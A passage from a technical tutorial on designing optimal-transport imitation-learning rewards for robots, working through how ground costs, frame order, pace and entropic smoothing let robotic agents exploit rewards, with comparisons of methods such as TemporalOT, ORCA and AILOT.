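| 5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The late carrier scores best only when w, the weight on the block, is between about 0.11 and 3. Below that range, the empty hand scores better because the cost penalizes a 5 cm delay more than leaving the block behind, which is a total failure at the task. Above it, the pusher scores better than the late carrier, which is a problem if shoving damages the block.

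A perfect copy of the expert has a distance of zero, so the empty hand counts towards exploitable slack once the margin reaches 0.5w. If training usually stops 0.05 short of a perfect match, the empty hand falls within that margin at any weight up to 0.1. Lowering the weight also weakens the Lipschitz bound. If the true reward is the block's position in metres, the Lipschitz constant L is 1/w, so halving the weight doubles the possible loss of true reward at a given distance.

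In practice, designers rarely set such a weight deliberately. It usually follows from the units, the type of distance or the features.

### Mixed units

Suppose the software records the hand in centimetres and the block in metres, and the designer adds the two differences. The block then has an effective weight of 0.01 relative to the hand. The empty hand, which ignores the block, has a total distance of 0.5, about a tenth of the late carrier's 5.05, so it earns the higher reward. Positions, angles, speeds and forces have no common unit, and Zhu and colleagues advise designers to normalise them so that no single coordinate dominates.

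PWIL divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. Without this step, performance fell significantly on every task except Hopper.

Standardising has its own weakness, because it gives a very large weight to any quantity that the expert barely varies. In the block task, the block's position has a standard deviation of about 0.35 metres. If the expert also holds its wrist at a height that varies by only 1 mm, an agent that carries the block with its wrist 2 mm too high has a ground cost of 2 per frame. An agent that leaves the block behind has an average ground cost of 1.41, so it scores better. Setting a lower limit on the standard deviation, equal to the smallest difference that matters for the task, prevents this.

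### Cosine distance ignores magnitude

The cosine distance between two vectors x and y is

1 − (x · y)/(‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The cosine distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

In the block task, with each state written as (hand, block), the expert starts at (0, 0), where the cosine distance is undefined, and all its later states lie in the direction (1, 1). An agent that carries the block 1 cm and stops is at (0.01, 0.01), which has a cosine distance of 0 from each of those later states. An agent that moves its hand without the block is 45 degrees away from them, which gives a cosine distance of about 0.29. The cosine distance therefore penalizes leaving the block behind but not carrying it only 1 cm.

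Measuring positions from a different point changes the angles between them, and therefore which exploits go unpenalized. States with many coordinates are also less likely to differ only in magnitude, which may be why the problem did not prevent OTR from working on simulated robots. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) still found that using Euclidean instead of cosine distance in OTR significantly affected its performance.

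Papagiannis and Li's Humanoid results show how poorly a cosine distance can track the task. They measured it on states and actions together, for policies trained by four methods. With 16 demonstrations, the averages were:

| Method | Cosine transport distance | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.290 | 2,101 |
| GAIL | 0.428 | 496 |
| AIRL | 1.034 | 4,396 |
| SIL | 0.182 | 6,380 |

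AIRL earned twice as much reward as the clone, although its behaviour was by far the least like the expert's by this measure. Someone choosing between the two by distance would have picked the worse policy. Papagiannis and Li suggest that a distance can be a more reliable test than the reward, because imitation aims to match the expert's distribution. That is reasonable if the goal is resemblance, but on Humanoid this distance was a poor guide to whether the robot could walk.

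### Image embeddings and small objects

With camera images, the simplest cost is the share of pixels that differ. Suppose a robot's arm covers 20% of the image and the block covers 0.5%. A misplaced block changes at most 1% of the pixels, half where it is and half where it should be. If an arm that is 5 cm out of place changes 3%, a robot that makes the right motions with an empty hand has a lower cost than one that carries the block but lags 5 cm behind.

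Designers therefore usually compare *embeddings*, lists of features that a neural network computes from each image. Whether an embedding gives the block enough weight depends on how the network was trained. For the door-opening task, Dadashi and colleagues trained an embedding on videos of 25 human demonstrations by aligning frames from the same stage of different videos. PWIL with this embedding opened the door consistently, even though the door's position changed between episodes.

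The method relies on features that show the stage of the task, and in successful demonstrations many features do. In the block task, the hand's position alone identifies every frame, so a network could align the videos perfectly without representing the block. Its cost would then have w = 0. Because the block never leaves the hand in the demonstrations, a designer needs images of failures to find the problem.

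SIL's learned cost offers some protection. If an agent leaves the block behind, the network can increase the transport cost by making the block more prominent in its features. But the network, like a discriminator, can also pick up irrelevant differences.

### Straight lines through walls

Suppose a robot starts beside a wall, 0.2 metres from a charger on the other side. To reach it, the robot must go 5 metres to a doorway and 5 metres back. In a demonstration of 100 frames, the expert spends 10 frames walking and 90 at the charger. Two agents compare as follows:

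| Behaviour | Straight-line cost | Walking-distance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the starting point | about 0.43 m | about 9.5 m |
| Reaches the charger after 30 frames | about 0.5 m | about 1 m |

With straight-line distance, the robot that never leaves scores better than the slow robot, which arrives late. The robot that stays is always within 0.2 metres of the charger, while the slow robot spends 20 extra frames at an average of 2.5 metres away. The slow robot scores far better with *geodesic distance*, which is measured along the route the robot must take.

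OTR's cosine distance also ignores walls, yet OTR scored a total of 384.0 on six datasets in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, compared with 378.0 for the true rewards. Offline training probably limited the harm from this by keeping the policy close to the recorded runs, which had to go around the walls. An agent that explores for itself has more opportunity to find the spot beside the wall.

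### Costs based on reachability

Geodesic distance needs a map. Yan and colleagues instead estimate from recorded runs which states lead to which others. Their method, PW-DICE, learns from recordings of the expert's states without actions, together with a larger collection of ordinary runs that do include actions. The ground cost between an agent state x and an expert state y is

c(x, y) = −R(x) + β · ‖g(x) − g(y)‖².

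Here g is an embedding trained to place consecutive states close together and other pairs far apart. R(x) is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert visits x to how often the ordinary runs do, with a small adjustment for states missing from those runs. The published formula has a plus sign in front of R, which would assign higher costs to expert-like states. The minus sign used here is consistent with the paper's derivation of an earlier method, SMODICE, as a special case.

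R depends only on the agent's state, so its total is the same under every plan. R is essentially the two-signed discriminator reward, trained on recorded runs instead of the agent's own, and can rely on irrelevant features in the same way. The information about walls comes from the embedding, because no recorded run passes directly from the starting point to the charger.

A distance based on reachability can make other important differences small. A peg just outside its socket is one step away from being inside, so the embedding tends to place the two states close together. The distance is also the same in both directions. Since an intact egg can break in a single step, a broken egg may count as close to an intact one even though the robot cannot undo the damage. Distances between states many steps apart are uncertain, since the training objective only requires such pairs to be far apart,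 without specifying how far.

Methods that train a Wasserstein critic, such as *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also have a ground cost, even if nobody chose it. Most limit the critic's slope with a gradient penalty, which measures slope per unit of Euclidean distance. A critic trained this way can have all the problems of mixed units and straight lines described above. The Euclidean restriction comes from the gradient penalty, although Yan and colleagues attribute it to the dual form of the Wasserstein distance. Zhu and colleagues describe a penalty from *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* that compares pairs of points using any distance the designer supplies.

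### Different bodies and mirror images

A person and a robot arm have different joints, so there may be no sensible way to measure the distance between their states. *Gromov–Wasserstein* matching avoids this by comparing distances within each body's own space. Given an expert distance d_E and an agent distance d_A, it looks for the plan Γ that minimises

Σ |d_E(x, x′) − d_A(y, y′)|^p · Γ(x, y) · Γ(x′, y′),

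summed over all pairs of expert states x, x′ and agent states y, y′. Two expert states that are far apart should match two agent states that are equally far apart. Zhu and colleagues describe an imitation method from 2022 that turns this plan into a reward.

The formula contains no distance between an expert state and an agent state, so it cannot distinguish a behaviour from its mirror image. Suppose the expert moves the block from 0 to 1 and the agent moves it from 0 to −1. Matching each expert position x to the agent position −x preserves every distance, so the cost is 0 and the agent gets a perfect score, even though it put the block on the wrong side of the table. An agent that does the whole task 3 metres away also gets a perfect score.

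The reward may also penalize a robot half as large as the expert for its shorter movements, even when it does the task well. Dividing all distances in each space by their average removes that penalty, but then an agent that moves the block only 10 cm also matches the expert perfectly.

A few known pairs of corresponding points, called keypoints, can rule out these exploits, and Zhu and colleagues mention a method that uses them to guide the matching. On a line, the distance to one keypoint is not enough to determine a position, since 1 and −1 are equally far from 0, but the distances to both the start and the target are enough. Three dimensions require four keypoints that do not lie in one plane.

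### A procedure for choosing and scaling a cost

1. List the quantities that success depends on, and check that each one affects the cost. For each quantity, take a demonstration, hold that quantity at its starting value and compute the transport cost of the altered run. In the block task this produces the empty hand. With images, record real failures or edit the object out of its correct position. If the cost barely changes, the features need to change, because no weight can restore information they do not contain.

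2. Divide each difference by the largest error that would be acceptable in that quantity. If 5 cm is acceptable for the hand and 2 cm for the block, an error of either size costs 1. Where nobody can state a tolerance, use the standard deviation in the demonstrations, with a lower limit. Zhu and colleagues recommend physical quantities such as task coordinates and safety margins over generic features when they are available.

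3. Collect some runs with harmless imperfections and some that fail, and compute the transport cost of each. Adjust the weights until every failure costs more than every harmless run, with room to spare. For the three agents above, a weight of 0.6 gives costs of 0.08 for the late carrier, 0.2 for the pusher and 0.3 for the empty hand. If no set of weights works, the cost probably omits something that the task depends on.

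4. Set the strength of any entropic regularisation relative to typical values of the finished cost, such as the median over pairs of states. Changing the units afterwards would change the amount of smoothing.

5. Repeat the comparison with the rewards that the agent will actually receive. With w = 0.6 and the reward 5 · exp(−5d), the late carrier earns an average of 3.35 per frame, the empty hand 1.85 and the pusher 1.84. The exponential has put the agent that never moves the block slightly ahead of the one that delivers it. If that order matters, the designer needs a flatter curve or a larger weight on the block.

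## Rewards that ignore order and pace

The ground costs in the previous section compare one agent state with one expert state. Even a ground cost that includes everything the task depends on doesn't include when each state occurred. A transport plan built on it ignores the order of frames in a run, so an agent can visit the right states in the wrong order without penalty.

### Plain transport does not penalise the wrong order

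Suppose a demonstration of opening a drawer has the frames closed, closed, open. An agent opens the drawer and then shuts it, so its frames are closed, open, closed. The optimal transport plan matches open to open and closed to closed, so the total transport cost is 0, the same as for a perfect copy. If the task is worth 1 when the drawer ends up open, the exploitable slack at margin zero is 1. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this example in abstract form. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another, in which an agent on a grid travels anticlockwise instead of clockwise, visits every subgoal in reverse order and gets the same reward as it would for the correct route.

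Physics rules out some of these exploits. For example, a robot can't carry a mug before grasping it, whatever the reward. The danger is greatest in tasks with steps that the agent can undo or reorder.

Plain transport also makes the reward for a step depend on the rest of the run. Take a demonstration with two frames, closed and open. If the agent's frames are closed and open, its first step gets a penalty of 0. If they are closed and closed, neither matches the open frame, and a plan that splits the mismatch evenly gives each step a penalty of 0.25, including the first, which is the same in both runs. Fu and colleagues warn that such shifting rewards can make training less stable.

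Zhu and colleagues list three parts of the calculation that can be changed to account for order: the objects that the plan matches, the ground cost, and the set of permitted plans. The first two repairs below restrict the permitted plans.

### Dynamic time warping lets the agent stall

*Dynamic time warping*, an alignment method from speech recognition, matches the first frame of one sequence to the first frame of the other, and the last to the last, without going backwards in time. One frame may match several consecutive frames of the other sequence, so the two can run at different speeds. In the drawer example, the agent's last frame must now match the open drawer, which raises the total cost from 0 to 1.

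However, nothing limits how many agent frames can match one expert frame. Suppose a robot on a track moves at most 1 metre per step and must reach the 6-metre mark. The demonstration has three frames, at 0, 2 and 6 metres. Two robots compare as follows:

| Robot's positions | Cost of each frame | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 5 |

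The second robot stops at 2 metres and never finishes, but its total is the same as the first robot's. Both robots get a penalty of 1 for their second frame. After that, the second robot is penalised only for its last frame, while the first is penalised for crossing the stretch of track that the demonstration skips. Huey and colleagues constructed a similar tie on a grid. When they trained a simulated arm to pull a lever, they observed agents stuck at an intermediate subgoal.

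Denser demonstrations help. With an extra frame at 4 metres, the finisher's cost falls to 3 and the staller's rises to 7.

### TemporalOT and the time band

Fu and colleagues' method, TemporalOT, keeps the transport plan's limit on how much weight each expert frame can take, which prevents this kind of stalling. It also allows agent frame i to match only expert frames from i − k to i + k. In their experiments on Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, agents learned best with a medium value of k. TemporalOT computes the ground cost by averaging the distance over a few consecutive frames, so a single misleading image has less influence.

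An implementer should apply the band to the plan itself. The printed objective multiplies the plan by the band but places the row and column limits on the unmasked plan, so any weight outside the band would count toward those limits without adding to the objective. The next equation in the paper places the limits on the masked plan, and *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes the method the same way.

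TemporalOT succeeded in 61.1% of episodes on average over nine tasks, with two demonstrations per task and goals that moved between episodes. Plain optimal transport succeeded in 35.5% with the better of two discount factors.

The band enforces order only roughly. In the drawer example, the optimal plan moves two frames by one step each, so a band with k = 1 allows it and the cost is still 0. With k = 10, the agent can swap any events up to ten steps apart without penalty.

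The band also assumes that the agent and the expert move at the same pace. Suppose the demonstration on the track now has seven frames, with a long pause at the start and then a faster movement than the robot can manage:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | |
| Prompt robot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
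| Slow robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The slow robot gets only halfway but has less than half the cost of the robot that finishes. Huey and colleagues describe the same failure on a grid. In this example, the failure comes from weighting every expert frame equally, which makes the pause count for five sevenths of the run. The band is not the cause, because plain transport gives identical totals.

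Experiments show the same sensitivity, mainly to uneven changes of speed. When Fu and colleagues evenly sped up a whole demonstration for a task in which the arm puts a basketball in a hoop, success fell from 94.4% at the original speed to 91.8% at double speed, 77.2% at triple speed and 43.8% at quadruple speed. Huey and colleagues kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. Even after they stretched the band to allow for a constant difference in speed, TemporalOT's average return was only 0.11 of the expert's, compared with 0.43 when the timing matched. *TimeRewarder* (2025) also reports near-zero success for TemporalOT when the agent's runs differ from the demonstration.

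### ORCA rewards subgoals covered in order

Huey and colleagues' own method, ORCA (short for ordered coverage alignment), drops the transport plan. It treats each demonstration frame as a subgoal and estimates how well the agent has covered all of them in order. The calculation has three parts:

1. P[t,j] measures how fully the agent occupies subgoal j at step t. It equals exp(−λd), where d is the distance between the two frames and λ is a temperature setting.
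2. C[t,j] measures how well the agent has covered subgoals 1 to j, in order, by step t: C[t,j] = max(C[t−1,j], C[t,j−1] · P[t,j]). For the first subgoal, C[t,1] is the highest P[t,1] so far.
3. The reward at step t is C[t,T−1] · P[t,T], where T is the number of demonstration frames.

The maximum lets the agent keep credit for subgoals it has already covered. The reward uses the current P[t,T] for the last subgoal, because with C[t,T] an agent that reached that subgoal once and then left would keep getting rewarded.

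Take three subgoals, with P = 0.9 for the subgoal the agent occupies and 0.1 for the others:

| Step | Subgoal occupied | C[t,1] | C[t,2] | P[t,3] | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 2 | Second | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| 3 | Third | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 1 | Third | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 2 | Second | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 3 | First | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

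An agent that reaches the subgoals in the correct order earns 0.819 in total, and one that reaches them in reverse order earns 0.027. An agent that reaches the second subgoal and stays there earns 0.171. ORCA also ranks the two robots on the track correctly. With λ = 1 and distances in metres, the prompt robot earns 1.56 and the slow one 0.06.

On ten Meta-world tasks with the uneven demonstrations, ORCA achieved an average of 0.50 of the expert's return, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT, 0.04 for plain transport and 0.01 for dynamic time warping. A simple hand-written rule that moves to the next subgoal once the agent is close enough scored 0.16, so ORCA improved on the best alternative about threefold, less than the 4.5-fold improvement reported in the paper's abstract.

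On four tasks in which a simulated humanoid must move its arms without falling, the average return was 43.3, compared with 6.55 for TemporalOT. Plain transport scored 14.67 on these tasks, according to the paper's appendix, so the gain over the best alternative is again about threefold. The humanoid reward also included a hand-written term for staying upright, so these results don't come from the demonstration alone.

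When the demonstrations matched the agent's timing, ORCA's lead was small, with an average of 0.57 compared with 0.47 for plain transport.

### ORCA's own shortcuts

Without pretraining, ORCA scored only 0.33 on those well-timed demonstrations. Huey and colleagues therefore pretrain the agent on TemporalOT's reward for the first half of training, then switch to ORCA. Pretraining helps when TemporalOT has some success. On the uneven Meta-world demonstrations, it made almost no difference on average (0.50 with it, 0.49 without). On the humanoid, where TemporalOT nearly always failed, the agent did better without pretraining, averaging a return of 62.9.

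In the stick-push task, the arm must pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle. In one of the failures without pretraining, the agent went straight for the bottle. Its arm started close enough to the stick to receive partial credit for grasping it, and skipping the grasp let it collect the reward for the final subgoal sooner.

Suppose grasping the stick gives a P of 0.9 for that subgoal, merely being near it gives 0.6, and the other two subgoals have a P of 0.9. In a ten-step episode, an agent that grasps the stick reaches the final subgoal at step 7 and earns 0.729 for each of four steps, or 2.9. An agent that skips the stick reaches it at step 3 and earns 0.486 for each of eight steps, or 3.9. Counting only the steps at the final subgoal, the agent that grasps the stick earns more only if the episode is longer than 14 steps. Discounting favours the shortcut further because its rewards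 arrive earlier.

Huey and colleagues prove that ORCA gives more reward for covering a missing subgoal, and for moving towards the next subgoal instead of waiting. But their proofs show only that coverage rises, and assume that the rest of the reward is unchanged. The reward also depends on closeness to the final frame. If the arm has to move away from the bottle to fetch the stick, that closeness falls, and the agent can lose reward even though it is making progress.

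*TimeRewarder* objects that ORCA's maximum lets an agent skip frames without penalty. This is nearly true when neighbouring frames look alike. With λ = 1, the setting used in the experiments, an agent whose frame is at a cosine distance of 0.05 from a skipped subgoal gets P = 0.95 for that subgoal and loses only 5% of its reward. The penalty is much larger when frames are easy to tell apart. In the three-subgoal example, going straight from the first subgoal to the third and staying there earns 0.171, far less than 0.819.

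The recursion also lets one agent frame cover any number of identical expert frames. If the expert holds a clamp shut for 60 frames while glue sets, an agent that shuts it for one frame gets the same coverage and reaches the final reward sooner by moving on early. ORCA is therefore unsuitable for tasks that depend on how long something lasts.

A subgoal that the agent cannot reach lowers the reward for everything after it, so the designer should remove frames that show unreachable subgoals. The agent also needs some information about its history, because the same state can earn different rewards depending on which subgoals it has already covered. In Meta-world, Huey and colleagues provided this information by giving the agent the fraction of the episode that had passed.

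### Matching transitions and looking ahead

*Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) also makes the reward depend on order, by matching *transitions* (pairs of consecutive states) instead of single states. In the drawer example, the expert's transitions are closed–closed and closed–open, while the agent's are closed–open and open–closed. The agent's open–closed transition has no match among the expert's, so shutting the drawer lowers the reward.

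Matching transitions captures only local order. Suppose an expert goes from the hall to the kitchen and back, then to the bedroom and back. An agent that visits the bedroom first makes the same transitions, so its cost is 0 even if the expert was fetching something from the kitchen to take to the bedroom.

The penalty for moving backwards also shrinks as the frame rate rises. If the expert moves a block 1 metre in 100 steps, each step covers 1 cm, and a backward transition over the same stretch is only about 1.4 cm from the forward one. An agent that moves the block correctly but stays 1 cm to the side of the expert's path is just as far from the expert's transitions.

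Chang and colleagues' method, OOPS, learned from one demonstration without actions on five simulated walking and running robots. Its better version reached at least 95% of the expert's return on four of them and 74% on Humanoid. A version of Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning that matches single states instead of transitions did worse on all five. But matching transitions can't be the only reason OOPS succeeded, because Sinkhorn Imitation Learning was also given transitions and scored no more than 17% on any robot. Chang and colleagues attribute much of OOPS's efficiency to a training algorithm that reuses old runs.

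A longer *lookahead* makes direction count for more. Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues (2024), in *Align Your Intents*, compare each state and the state k steps later:

c(i, j) = ‖ψ(s_i) − ψ(e_j)‖² + ‖ψ(s_{i+k}) − ψ(e_{j+k})‖².

Here s is an agent state, e is an expert state, and ψ is an embedding trained so that the squared distance between two states grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them. Near the end of a run, the last state is used in place of any state that would come after it.

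With ordinary positions instead of the embedding, a lookahead of 20 steps raises the distance for moving the block backwards from 1.4 cm to about 28 cm. It also penalises the wrong speed, giving an agent that moves forwards at half the expert's speed a distance of about 7 cm. The comparison still misses swaps between longer segments, such as visiting the two rooms in the wrong order when each visit lasts much longer than the lookahead.

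The method, AILOT, labels recorded runs with rewards, as OTR does. On the nine walking, hopping and running datasets it scored 732.8 in total, about 47 points more than OTR and 40 more than training on the true rewards. On six maze datasets it scored 427.9 to OTR's 396.2. AILOT differs from OTR in its embedding as well as its lookahead, and Bobrin and colleagues credit the embedding for the gains. Walking is also a repeated cycle, so a high score on it is weak evidence that the lookahead enforces the order of a task.

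### Scheduling the discount factor

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, found a failure that depends on training as well as on the reward. In the basketball task, the agent swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper along the expert's path to the basket. During exploration it sometimes lifted the ball, but then dropped it or failed to carry it further. Those attempts earned more reward at the start but much less later, so the agent stopped trying to lift the ball.

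Their remedy uses a low discount factor at first, so that later rewards hardly count, and raises it as the agent masters more of the demonstration. Once the agent can follow the first k steps, the discount factor is

γ = α^(1/k), with α = 0.2.

The reward at step k + 1 then has a weight of 0.2, and later rewards have smaller weights. At k = 10, γ is 0.85, and at k = 100 it is 0.98.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps. Sweeping the ball away costs 0.3 per step for the first 20 steps and 0.1 afterwards. Lifting and dropping it costs 0.1 per step at first and 0.4 afterwards. The discounted totals are:

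| Behaviour | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the ball away | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Lift it, then drop it | 19.9 | 0.8 |

With the lower discount factor, lifting becomes the better choice, and the agent can practise it before learning to carry the ball.

To measure progress, the algorithm matches each agent frame to the nearest demonstration frame and finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of the matched frame numbers. For the frame numbers 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, that length is 5. The algorithm raises k by one when the agent's length over the first k + 1 steps is at least 90% of the lowest length between any two demonstrations, so it needs at least two demonstrations. It also matches frames using the same distance as the reward, so if the features barely capture the ball, moving an empty gripper along the right path will count as progress.

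Adding the schedule to plain transport gave the highest final success rate on seven of nine Meta-world tasks. It beat every fixed discount factor tested, from 0.9 to 0.99. The progress measure itself worked poorly as a reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that it gives no further guidance once every agent frame is closest to its counterpart, even if the frames are still far apart. In later tests by Fu and colleagues, with moving goals and two demonstrations instead of ten, the schedule averaged 35.9%, barely above plain transport with a fixed discount factor of 0.9.

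### Aligning only the recent past

Most of the rewards above need a complete run. Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *ReGIL*, calculate each reward from recent frames only, using a single demonstration:

1. Find the demonstration frames that look most like the agent's current frame, and take the latest of them as an endpoint.
2. Align the agent's recent frames with any stretch of the demonstration up to that endpoint, using a form of dynamic time warping that can start anywhere.
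3. Give a reward equal to minus the average cost per agent frame.

This avoids rewards that depend on the future, but it doesn't penalize stalling. Several agent frames can match the same expert frame, so a robot that stays at the demonstration's first frame has an alignment cost of 0 at every step and earns the highest possible reward.

ReGIL discourages this through a mechanism separate from the reward. Early in training, the robot replays the expert's actions from the matched part of the demonstration. ReGIL stores the successful attempts and penalises the policy for departing from them, reducing the penalty over time. A person or sensor must identify which attempts succeed.

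When tested with the same exploration method, ReGIL's reward did better than TemporalOT's on Meta-world and about equally well on LIBERO, another set of simulated manipulation tasks. Both rewards did much better than one that compares single frames. On a real robot arm, with less than an hour of training per task, ReGIL succeeded in 80.0% of attempts at three tasks with targets in varying positions. Cloning the stored successes without a reward reached 68.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). When the targets stayed where they were in the demonstration, both methods reached 96.7%. The robot results are therefore stronger evidence for the guided exploration than for the reward.

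### Choosing by task

Whether to use a reward that ignores order and pace depends on whether an agent could fail the task by doing the right things in the wrong order or at the wrong speed.

- **Neither matters.** In steady walking, the agent repeats the same movements and no stage has to come first. Plain transport is adequate and has the fewest settings.
- **Only order matters.** In assembly, each part must go on before the next, but the robot can take its time. ORCA suits this best. The designer should remove duplicate and unreachable frames and compare the total reward of a correct run with that of a run that skips each important subgoal. Pretraining with TemporalOT is worthwhile only if TemporalOT succeeds some of the time.
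- **Only pace matters.** A robot that polishes a surface at a set speed can start in any corner. A cost with a lookahead of several steps records speed without fixing the overall order.
- **Both matter.** Gluing requires the right sequence and enough time at each stage. TemporalOT with a narrow band is the most direct option, but the agent must be able to keep up with the demonstration. If it can't, the designer should first slow the demonstration to a speed the agent can reach.

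Discount scheduling can be added to transport rewards when early steps, such as grasping, make later ones possible. It also improved a discriminator-based method on five of the nine Meta-world tasks.

None of these methods restores information missing from the ground cost. Fu and colleagues trained an agent to place a block in a hole, but it moved its arm to the hole at the right time and left the block behind. The researchers suspect that the image features barely captured the block because it was nearly the same colour as the table.

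## How much to smooth the reward

A reward can cover everything the task depends on, in the right order, and still be hard to train on. If it is high only at the expert's exact states, an agent that starts elsewhere gets no guidance towards them. *Smoothing* is any step that makes the learned reward change more gradually between similar behaviours. It guides the agent from further away, but also gives near-misses almost as much reward as successes.

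### Temperature and exponential squashing

Suppose a robot must push a peg into a socket, and the reward is exp(−d/τ), where d is the peg's distance from the socket in centimetres. The *temperature* τ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance.

| τ | Reward 1 cm short | Reward 50 cm away | Gain from moving 1 cm closer, from 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | below 10⁻²¹ | below 10⁻²¹ |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
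| 100 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.006 |

At τ = 1 the reward clearly separates success from a near-miss, but an agent 50 cm away learns nothing by moving. At τ = 100 that agent can tell which way to move, but it gets 99% of the reward for leaving the peg 1 cm short. If training usually ends 1% short of the expert's learned return, a policy that always leaves the peg there is within the usual margin even though it fails the task, so the exploitable slack is the whole value of the task.

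The exponentials in OTR and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning squash rewards in the same way. A formula such as 5 · exp(−5d) has a temperature of 0.2 in the units of the ground cost. It favours agents that copy only the easy part of a task, and it also gives all large errors nearly the same reward. The reward is almost zero at distances of both 2 and 20, so an agent that is already failing has little incentive to avoid failing more badly.

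Smoothing the learned reward doesn't smooth the true one. The true reward still depends on whether the peg enters the socket, so the bound on lost true return is as weak as before.

### Entropic regularisation and Sinkhorn iterations

Transport-based rewards usually get their smoothing from *entropic regularisation*, which spreads the transport plan over more matches. Instead of the cheapest plan, it looks for the plan Γ that minimises

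Σ c(x, y) · Γ(x, y) + ε · KL(Γ ‖ μ ⊗ ν).

Here μ and ν are the agent's and the expert's distributions, and μ ⊗ ν is the plan that matches every agent state to every expert state in proportion to their weights. The Kullback–Leibler term KL measures how far Γ is from μ ⊗ ν, and ε sets the weight of this term. As ε approaches 0, the result approaches an ordinary optimal plan.

The main attraction is speed. Zhu and colleagues give the time for an exact solution with N states on each side as proportional to N³ log N, while each *Sinkhorn iteration* takes time proportional to N². The algorithm is short:

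1. Replace every entry c of the cost matrix with exp(−c/ε), so that cheap matches are near 1 and expensive ones near 0.
2. Rescale each row so that it adds up to the weight of that agent state.
3. Rescale each column so that it adds up to the weight of that expert state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both correct.

Suppose the expert spends half its time at position 0 and half at position 10, the ground cost is squared distance, and the agent is a perfect copy. The ground cost is 0 for matching a position to itself and 100 for matching it to the other. With ε = 50, the first step turns these values into 1 and 0.135. Each row then adds up to 1.135, and rescaling it to add up to 0.5 gives entries of 0.440 and 0.060. The columns now also add up to 0.5, so no more rescaling is needed. The final plan sends 12% of the weight to the wrong position, which gives a transport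 cost of 11.9 even though the agent copies the expert perfectly.

For any ε, the share of weight sent to the wrong position is

p = exp(−100/ε) / (1 + exp(−100/ε)),

and the copy's transport cost is 100p.

A very small ε causes numerical trouble. At ε = 0.1, the first step computes exp(−1000), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The standard remedy is to do the calculation with logarithms. Zhu and colleagues warn that the iterations also slow down as the plan gets sharper.

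### When parking beats copying

An agent that parks at position 5 is 5 away from both expert positions, so its transport cost is 25. Only one plan is possible, the fully spread one, so the KL term is zero and the total cost is 25 for every value of ε.

| ε | Copy, transport cost alone | Copy, including the KL term | Parked agent, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 6.9 | 25 |
| 50 | 11.9 | 28.3 | 25 |
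| 91 | 25.0 | 36.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 26.9 | 38.0 | 25 |

If the cost includes only the transport term, the parked agent scores better than the perfect copy once ε exceeds about 91, where p passes one quarter. If the cost also includes the KL term, the parked agent scores better once ε exceeds about 41. An implementer should therefore check which total the software returns. OTR's reward formula uses the transport cost alone, while Zhu and colleagues include the KL term in the regularised cost.

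A trained agent can also behave in other ways. With the KL term included, an agent that divides its time evenly between two positions does best by stopping short of each expert position, by 0.07 at ε = 20 and by 1.45 at ε = 40. From ε = 50 upwards, it does best by parking at 5. On transport cost alone, moderate smoothing can instead favour overshooting the expert positions. At ε = 50, an agent that goes to −1 and 11 has a cost of 11.0, compared with 11.9 for the copy, because moving the two positions further apart reduces the weight that crosses between them.

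As ε grows, the transport plan approaches one that matches every agent state equally with every expert state, and the transport cost approaches the average squared distance between agent and expert states paired at random. The agent minimises that average by staying at the expert's mean position. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, that position may be inside the obstacle.

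Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing ε on the same scale as typical ground costs. In this example, the average cost between two expert states is 50, so ε = 50 follows their advice. But at that value, the parked agent ranks above the copy when the KL term is included. The typical cost gives a scale for ε, but it doesn't determine which multiples of that cost are safe.

### Removing the bias

The *Sinkhorn divergence* corrects the order by subtracting what each distribution costs when matched to itself:

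S_ε(μ, ν) = W_ε(μ, ν) − ½ W_ε(μ, μ) − ½ W_ε(ν, ν),

where W_ε is the minimised total with the KL term included. For a perfect copy all three costs are equal, so the divergence is 0 at any ε.

At ε = 91, the parked agent's cost is 25 against the expert and 0 against itself, because it occupies only one position. The expert's cost against itself is 36.9, and subtracting half of that gives the parked agent a divergence of 25 − 18.5, or about 6.5. The expert's self-cost is the same for every agent, so the correction affects the ranking only through the agent's self-cost, which lowers the copy's divergence because the copy occupies two positions.

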